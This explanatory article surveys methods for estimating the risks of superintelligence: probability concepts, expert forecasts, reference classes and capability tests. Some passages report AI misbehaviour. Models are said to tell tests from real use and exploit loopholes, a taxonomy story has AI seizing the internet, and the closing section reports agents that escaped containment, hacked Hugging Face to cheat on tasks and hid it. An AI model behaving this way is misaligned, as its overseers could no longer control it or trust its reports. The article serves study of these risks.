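# Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Superintelligence: Methods, Unknowns and the Research Field

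## What is being assessed, and why ordinary methods fall short

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have spent more than two decades trying to estimate how likely one would be to end human life or human control of the future, how much it could add to health, wealth and knowledge, and how the risks compare with the benefits. Because nobody has observed a superintelligence, they have no past cases to count and work from arguments, models and expert judgement instead. Their estimates differ enormously, and much of the research is about how to make them.

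### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can, because in his view they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would be made of, so networked computers could qualify.

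An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which emphasizes permanence. A Nazi-style empire that nobody could ever overthrow might well meet the definition, but one that lasted ten years would not, however horrible it was, because humanity could recover from it.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) follows the usual rule of multiplying the two. For example, a flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do $5 million of damage is a risk of $5,000 a year. Bostrom divides severity into the number of people affected and how badly each of them fares.

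Expected value extends the same arithmetic to good outcomes as well as bad ones. For each possible outcome *i* of a decision, with probability *p* and value *v*:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $3. By the same calculation, a measure that lowers the probability of eight billion deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. This is why even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe could plausibly score very highly, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The multiplication also magnifies mistakes. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the same measure saves eight lives in expectation, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by intuition.

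### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some threats to humanity have a usable record. An asteroid would have to be considerably more than a kilometre across to threaten the species, and Bostrom (2006) reports in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* that the average gap between impacts of that size is more than 500,000 years. The chance of a strike in any given century is therefore below about 1 in 5,000. This is a frequentist probability, which uses the rate of past events as a guide to the future.

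A Bayesian probability, by contrast, is how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some of those involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people who had to decide did not know this, so for them the risk was real. Bostrom argues that decisions can only rest on the best estimate available at the time.

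Only Bayesian probabilities are available for superintelligence. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that human extinction has no relative frequency because it has never happened. Nobody could ever observe such a frequency, because extinction would leave no one to record it. Humanity's survival through hundreds of thousands of years of natural hazards gives some reassurance about those hazards, though less than it seems to, because only survivors can draw the inference. It gives no reassurance about a technology that did not exist during those years.

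Anyone who states a degree of belief has to give reasons that others can attack, and has to revise the belief by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. In the theorem's simplest form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one assessor starts with a 1% belief in catastrophe and another with 50%, and both then see evidence that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They move to about 3% and 75%. Had the evidence been ten thousand times as probable, both would have ended at 99% or more, and their starting points would hardly have mattered. In most sciences, evidence eventually accumulates to that degree. In the study of existential risk it is sparse, and so, as Beard and colleagues stress, the starting belief (the "prior") affects the conclusion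 far more than it normally would.

Some people doubt that numbers help under these conditions. Rowe and Beard note that many people in public health still prefer frequencies, and that the charity evaluator GiveWell leans towards less quantified assessment because a precise figure encourages overconfidence. They argue that the precision required depends on the use. An insurer needs an accurate probability, but someone choosing which of two dangers to work on needs to know only which is more likely, and a group that wants to coordinate may need only an upper bound that everyone can accept.

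A range can convey uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but readers misuse ranges too. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, held with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They rightly conclude that if the evidence cannot exclude 7% a year, the danger deserves more attention than others known to be far smaller. A policymaker may instead take the width of the range to mean that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk.

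### A reactor and an AI system

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also deal with catastrophes that hardly ever happen, but their methods do not simply carry over to superintelligence. They make up for the shortage of reactor meltdowns by studying parts such as pumps, which fail much more often. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles the record for American commercial plants, mostly with data from 2006 to 2020. It covers parts ranging from air-operated valves and emergency diesel generators to fuses and filters, and it separates pumps that fail to start from those that start and then fail to run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the results in its risk models of the plants.

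Given such a list, an analyst can calculate the probability of an accident that has never occurred. If each of two backup generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 first did this on a large scale, using diagrams called fault trees and event trees. This method assumes that the analyst knows what the parts are, how they connect and roughly how they can fail.

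A general-purpose AI system meets none of these conditions well. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that a modern neural network does not separate into smaller mechanisms with their own failure rates, despite much research into the internal workings of such networks. Developers also change the system through further training and replace it with new releases, so a failure rate measured in spring may describe a system that nobody runs by autumn. The system can find new ways to fail too, for instance by meeting its stated objective in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

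A general-purpose AI system operating in an open-ended environment can fail in ways that are hard to enumerate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, identifies this as the main difference from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where analysts can specify failures and set bounds on them. The resulting harm also depends on who uses the system, against what target and with what defences in place.

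Testing does not fill this gap, because AI models, unlike pumps, may behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For an existential catastrophe, only the catastrophe itself would provide conclusive data. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, but that method requires survivors who can learn from the error.

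Reactor analysts also use expert judgement, alongside historical data and component tests, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes. But they use it to fill gaps in a structure they already understand, while an assessor of superintelligence needs it to work out the structure itself. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the engineering discipline of tracing each path from hazard to harm, but replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, which seems to be about as much precision as the evidence supports.

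### From single estimates to reviews of method

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on his subject. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among many ways humanity could end. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk from all causes below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

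Bostrom's 2006 article lists other estimates of this kind from those years. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five hundred years above 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. These estimates measure different things. Leslie's is about the species over five centuries, Rees's is about civilisation over one, and Bostrom gave no date for his. Bostrom also conceded that people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it.

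A research field nonetheless grew up around these questions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe its aims as identifying existential risks, mapping their possible causes and understanding the ethics. Writing from within the field, they criticised it and urged it to diversify and to draw on newer work in risk assessment. By then, others had begun to examine where the probabilities came from.

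Tonn and Stiefel (2013) observed in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of extinction high, but that none of their estimates used a rigorous method suited to the purpose. They compared seven possible methods. The simplest is to ask a person for a probability after some reflection. In another, the "whole evidence" Bayesian method, the assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judges each in turn.

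In evidential reasoning, the assessor considers each piece of evidence separately and can leave some belief unassigned. For example, human adaptability might support a 30% belief that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% belief that it does not, leaving 60% assigned to neither. A formula then combines the beliefs from each piece of evidence. Bayesian networks, the fourth candidate, link causes and effects in a diagram with a conditional probability at every link.

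Tonn and Stiefel counted three further methods as innovative. One is to build a causal model of extinction and search existing knowledge for anything relevant to its parts. Another is to have assessors imagine extinction scenarios until they can think of no more, then judge what share of all possible futures such scenarios make up. The third is to use a computer to model large numbers of possible worlds. Tonn and Stiefel judged all seven methods on criteria including the effort required, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields, and recommended combining the methods.

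Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed existing research, collecting 67 claims about the probability of catastrophe across 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (making good use of the little evidence there is), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. An asterisk marks a rating they were less confident in.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
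|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
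| Weighting experts by reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

No method is best overall. The three strongest (Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation) are all hard for a small group to use. The risk analyst Seth Baum argued that good methods take more effort. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), the three reviewers agreed but held that the field could easily do better on both quality and effort. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, added that good risk analysis includes knowing when a careful analysis is worth the effort and when a decision needs no risk analysis at all.

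Formal methods are also less reliable than they seem. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Purely analytical arguments also produce widely different estimates. The "doomsday argument", which infers how long humanity will last from our position in its history, has produced estimates ranging from a chance of under 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century.

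Of the sources the review covered, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues recommended gathering opinion through structured elicitation, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They singled out AI as a subject that needed this, because most of its estimates came from unstructured surveys. They also complained that researchers kept citing badly made estimates when better ones existed, and left out their reasoning and uncertainty for fear of looking less credible.

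The ratings are the informal judgement of a few reviewers, and they cover only probability, not severity. More seriously, there may be no expertise to elicit. Beard and colleagues report that Granger Morgan, a specialist in expert elicitation, warned against using subjective opinion on highly ambiguous phenomena for which reliable experts may not exist. Superintelligence is an obvious candidate. A Delphi panel can usefully show how uncertain its members are and why, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

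### The order of work

An assessor of superintelligence first has to define the outcome and the time span, if only to avoid the confusion in Leslie's, Rees's and Bostrom's figures. The next task is to gather the evidence and state what is missing from it. The assessor can then break the path to catastrophe into steps, build a model that attaches a number to each, and ask experts for the numbers that no data supply. The experts' past forecasts are the best guide to whether they deserve trust. The assessor has to combine their estimates and, where the experts still disagree, find out what the disagreement is about. The benefits need their own estimates before anyone can weigh them against the risks. The standards of the institutions that do this work, and of the people who fund it, also affect how reliable the final number is.

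## Choosing the outcome and the time span

In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The same panel gave a 2% probability to an AI-caused global catastrophe by that date. The figures differ because they cover different harms, yet a newspaper could accurately report either one as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster. An estimate can also change depending on what part AI must play, how long the forecast runs, and what the forecaster should assume about the world in the meantime.

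### How much harm

The panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the 62%, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the 2%. LEAP's questions define a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 in the other question.

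The two answers are consistent, because almost any global catastrophe caused by AI would also count as a major harm event. Dividing one median by the other suggests that about one in thirty futures with a major harm event by 2050 also contains a global catastrophe. This estimate is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.

In the 62% question, an event that does $100 billion in damage counts even if nobody dies. The panel most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Much of the 62% therefore reflects the risk of expensive computer system failures, and the figure is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

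Lawmakers and other researchers use different thresholds. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The figure of 50 was a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set it at 100. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

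*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked instead about extinction or something comparably bad.

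| Source | Harm | AI's part in it | Time span | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A very large model contributes materially, in one of three listed ways | None | None |
| LEAP, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI drives the event | To the end of 2050 | None |
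| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI is the direct cause | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None, or slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| MIT Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as authoritarian lock-in | The harm arises from one of 24 AI risks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual, or pragmatic safety measures |
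| AI Impacts survey (Grace and colleagues) | Human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | AI advances, or human inability to control AI | None, or 100 years | None |

Any definition that can be met by either a number of deaths or a sum of money implies a dollar value per death. LEAP's definition of a major harm event uses 50 deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $2 billion per death. The Delphi study uses the same sum but a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. SB 53's thresholds imply $20 million per death or serious injury. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts made by AI models includes a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, about $2.2 million per death. The highest of these values is 20,000 times the lowest, and it seems unlikely that anyone intended so large a difference.

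This affects how to read the Delphi study's best-known result, that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A cyberattack that cost over $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. So would a "total surveillance state", because the scale published by MIT FutureTech, which hosts the study's data, covers ten kinds of harm, and experts were told to use whichever reached the highest level. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms listed at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to the level for 100 million deaths than to the level for one million.

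The probability of AI killing 10% of humanity can be much higher than the probability of AI causing extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but only a 3% chance of AI extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. Quoting the 12% figure as the risk of extinction overstates the experts' median estimate fourfold.

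### What AI has to do with it

Suppose a terrorist group releases a virus that it could not have designed without an AI system. Under SB 53, the deaths count toward a "catastrophic risk" if the model gave expert-level help with the weapon, unless it only repeated information that was publicly available elsewhere. The law also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and one that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It excludes lawful federal government activity, so a military AI system could kill thousands of people without creating a catastrophic risk under the law.

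LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, which the institute elsewhere describes as AI being the "proximate cause". Under that wording, it is much less clear whether the virus counts. In their written reasons, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own. Experts put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 4.2% from any cause and 2% from AI. Individual forecasters may differ partly because they classify the same catastrophes differently.

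In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked one random group of AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. They asked another group how likely this was to result from human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. A factor of two between AI Impacts figures is therefore not evidence that the respondents disagree about the future.

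### By when

The experts' probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These look like three degrees of alarm. If the yearly risk *h* stays constant, however, the probability over *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and solving for *h* gives about 0.07% a year up to the end of 2030, 0.09% a year from then to 2050, and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. Almost all of the increase comes from the longer period. The calculation also brings out something odd in the forecasts, since one might expect the yearly risk to climb steeply as AI systems become more capable. The panel may expect safeguards to keep pace, or people may just find it hard to tell 2% from 5% when the dates are so far off.

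Some figures have no time limit, including those in SB 53 and the answers to the main AI Impacts question. When Grace and colleagues added "within the next 100 years" for a third group of respondents, the median was still 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without the limit. Either respondents expect nearly all the danger to fall within those 100 years, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

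A definition can also limit how long the harm may take, separately from the forecast's deadline. LEAP's definition requires 10% of humanity to die within a single five-year period, so a steady loss of 1% a year would not count, even if it went on for a century and left little more than a third of the population. The word "permanent" causes the opposite problem. A forecast that humanity will permanently lose control before 2100 is also a forecast about every century afterwards, and nobody alive in 2100 could say for certain whether it had come true.

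### Under what conditions

LEAP's experts also gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of an outcome if something else happens. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
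| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

An unconditional forecast is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would arrive at 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2% by 2050. Another forecaster who agreed about the danger in each scenario but thought rapid progress 90% likely would get 4.6%. The rapid row is the relevant one for assessing superintelligence, because the headline 2% also includes futures in which nothing like superintelligence exists by 2030.

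A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate each risk twice, first under business as usual and then with pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures. With these measures, the number of risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. LEAP's questions did not specify a response, and some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10%. A low forecast made on that basis does not show that action is unnecessary, because it depends on people acting.

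### What counts as disempowerment

Disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future with or without mass death, is much harder to define than a number of deaths. The organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100, and the 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25%. Several added comments, which show that the respondents did not all interpret the question the same way.

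One respondent did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that keeps many human values, even if the successors are AIs and make all the decisions. Taken literally, the term covers this case, since humans would have given up control and could not take it back. Another respondent would not count any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different probabilities of disempowerment. A third respondent asked how much control most people have even now over how they spend their time, which raises the question of whether the term refers to humanity as a species or to individual people. If one dictator ruled the world for ever with the help of obedient AI, humanity as a species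 would still be in charge, but almost every human would have lost all say.

It helps to separate who is in control from how good the future is. One attendee did this, putting the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment considerably higher, but adding that disempowerment might not make the future bad. On this approach, handing control to a chosen successor counts as disempowerment, but it is an existential catastrophe only if it makes humanity's prospects drastically worse. An obvious objection is that choosing an heir is itself an exercise of control. This seems right if humanity as a whole makes the choice and could refuse, but it is much less convincing if a few companies make it in a race that none of them feels able to leave.

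*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging separately whether humans survive biologically, whether civilisation keeps enough of its capacity, and whether people retain meaningful agency. It treats biological extinction as existential because it assumes that humanity's prospects would end with it. Counting successors as a continuation of humanity would first require a definition of continuity, which none of the surveys above provides.

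### Who intends the killing

Extinction is easier to define, but it can come about in very different ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort these into five classes by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced he was moving into AI safety when he received a Fields Medal in 2026. They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and illustrate each class with a story.

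1. **Nobody.** Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate. Solar panels earn more than crops, farming ends, and most of the remaining humans starve.
2. **States.** Governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and small violations escalate into a world war.
3. **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, planning to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds. The bargaining fails.
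4. **Individuals.** People who want humanity to end rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works.
5. **AI itself.** AI systems take over the internet and win a war with the help of human allies. Later, when they no longer need people, they harvest all living things for materials.

Each scenario goes only into the first class it fits. For the last four classes, an intention to kill only some people is enough if almost everyone dies as a result.

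The classes cover every case only because the first includes whatever the others leave out. Because AI comes last in the ordering, its class contains only scenarios in which no human meant to kill. A war between two states that an AI system had provoked would be attributed to the states. Even the fifth story is a doubtful fit, since humans fighting one another kill a large part of humanity before the machines kill the rest. The scheme is useful for checking whether a forecaster has overlooked a route to extinction, but not for estimating how likely each route is. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and they also leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

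In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Many researchers use it for existential risk from any source, including catastrophes that people survive. Gowers states which meaning he intends, but that explanation is lost when someone quotes a figure from such a discussion on its own.

### Harms that a takeover question misses

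A question about AI takeover leaves out the risk that people will use AI to seize power. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from MIT, lists the concentration of power in a few hands and the loss of human agency to machines as separate risks. The experts rated concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and it was also among the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with safety measures. An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted could make this danger worse.

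LEAP used a published index of democracy, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. Such a change would not be captured by a count of deaths and need not be permanent, so it could fall outside both of the usual definitions of disaster. The Delphi study's scale is broad but has no category for harm to animals or AI systems.

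### A checklist for published figures

- **What is the mildest event that would count?** Look for the word "or", and take the easiest alternative.
- **What exactly did the respondents read?** Grace and colleagues put their results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although all three questions also covered disempowerment.
- **Would the event count if a human pulled the trigger?** If the wording does not settle this, forecasters will have settled it in different ways.
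- **When does the period end, and must the harm itself be sudden?** Convert figures with different end dates to yearly rates before comparing them.
- **What does the figure assume about AI progress and about safety measures?** A forecast that expects governments to step in cannot show that they have no need to.
- **Is it a mean or a median?** A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the typical view. The main AI Impacts question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.
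- **Does it cover one risk or all of them?** The Delphi study's 24 risks overlap, so nobody can add up their probabilities to get a total.
- **Could an observer tell afterwards whether it had happened?** A count of deaths passes this test fairly easily, and "permanent disempowerment" does not.

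## Gathering evidence, and what is missing from it

Once the outcome and the deadline are settled, an assessor can look for evidence in past events that resemble the arrival of superintelligence, tests of today's AI systems, records of harm those systems have caused, and expert judgement. Expert judgement cannot make up for a lack of the other three kinds of evidence. People struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues observe in their account of the workshop on AI risk modelling.

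The workshop's 22 participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Jackson and colleagues published the results in September 2026, adding literature reviews and analysis of their own. They focused on catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of an AI system. They aimed to list open questions about data, model structure and institutions rather than answer them. Participants found serious faults in every kind of data, even in cybersecurity, where the records are better than for most AI risks.

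### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. Someone planning a railway, for example, can begin with how far earlier railways ran over budget. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied the outside view to superhuman artificial general intelligence and knew of nobody who had done so before. The table gives the resulting estimates of the probability of human extinction within 50 years.

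| Reference class | Source of the number | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons | Estimated chance that each one ends humanity | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | A record with no extinctions, adjusted for its shortness | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
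| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Products such as cars, drugs and meat | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The mean for intelligent species is more than a thousand times the mean for known threats, so the choice between these classes largely determines the answer. Choices within a class matter almost as much. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so dividing that half by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25% per species. Dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three figures use the same fossil evidence, but the first assumes superintelligence would be like humans, while the other two treat it as a randomly chosen species of great ape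 or primate.

Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight, partly because many arguments about AI risk are really about intelligence in general. If nearly any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to gather resources, animals should show this tendency too. One objection is that humans wiped out other species through hunting, disease and over-harvesting, which may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff replies that in each case a species used its surroundings without regard to its neighbours. A better objection, which Freitas-Groff also raises, is that people may get to design the AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

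The inventions raise a different difficulty, because none of them has ended humanity and a plain frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard Bayesian correction that acts as if the record began with half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

*P* = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting seven past inventions gives 6.25% and counting 81 gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. The result depends on how many past inventions the assessor thinks looked threatening at the time, which is subjective. A short record also rules out very little. Even if each invention had a 48% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving seven of them.

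The problem remains when the classes are combined. An ordinary weighted average gives a risk of extinction within 50 years of about 4%. A geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives the highest figures less weight, gives about 0.03%. Freitas-Groff's overall estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%, based on cases such as the share of assets that governments and companies hold. This method therefore makes loss of control look much more likely than extinction.

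Critics call the exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff accepts some of this but points out that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. That seems right, and it is probably the best use of the method. The numbers are too imprecise to settle an argument, but they make it hard to dismiss extinction as a one-in-a-billion fantasy, and most of the classes don't support a probability above 50%.

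### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, not how much harm it will cause. For example, a test can establish quite firmly that a model can find a serious flaw in widely used software. Whether this harms anyone depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and how quickly the software's owners repair the flaw. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks. Evaluators also design most tests to be repeatable under simplified conditions, whereas a risk model has to account for attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

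Even as measures of ability, tests become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of those.

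METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Adding more tasks would not remove all of the difficulty. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. If three successive models score 80%, 90% and 95%, the scores show their order but not which step was the larger gain in ability. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down need a scale with equal steps.

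Models with high test scores can also do poor work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, is the easiest to test, and developers can also train models most effectively on it. Assessors who extrapolate from scores on this work may therefore expect too much of AI in fields that depend on judgement.

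The workshop participants wanted tests tailored to particular risk scenarios and a standard format for reporting results, so that outsiders could compare models. They welcomed a move towards open-ended tests that are closer to real-world conditions, such as the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges". These changes would improve the evidence about what models can do, but researchers would still need another way to estimate the probability of harm.

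### Incidents

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. They concealed what they were doing. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a postmortem. In September, Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build biological weapons.

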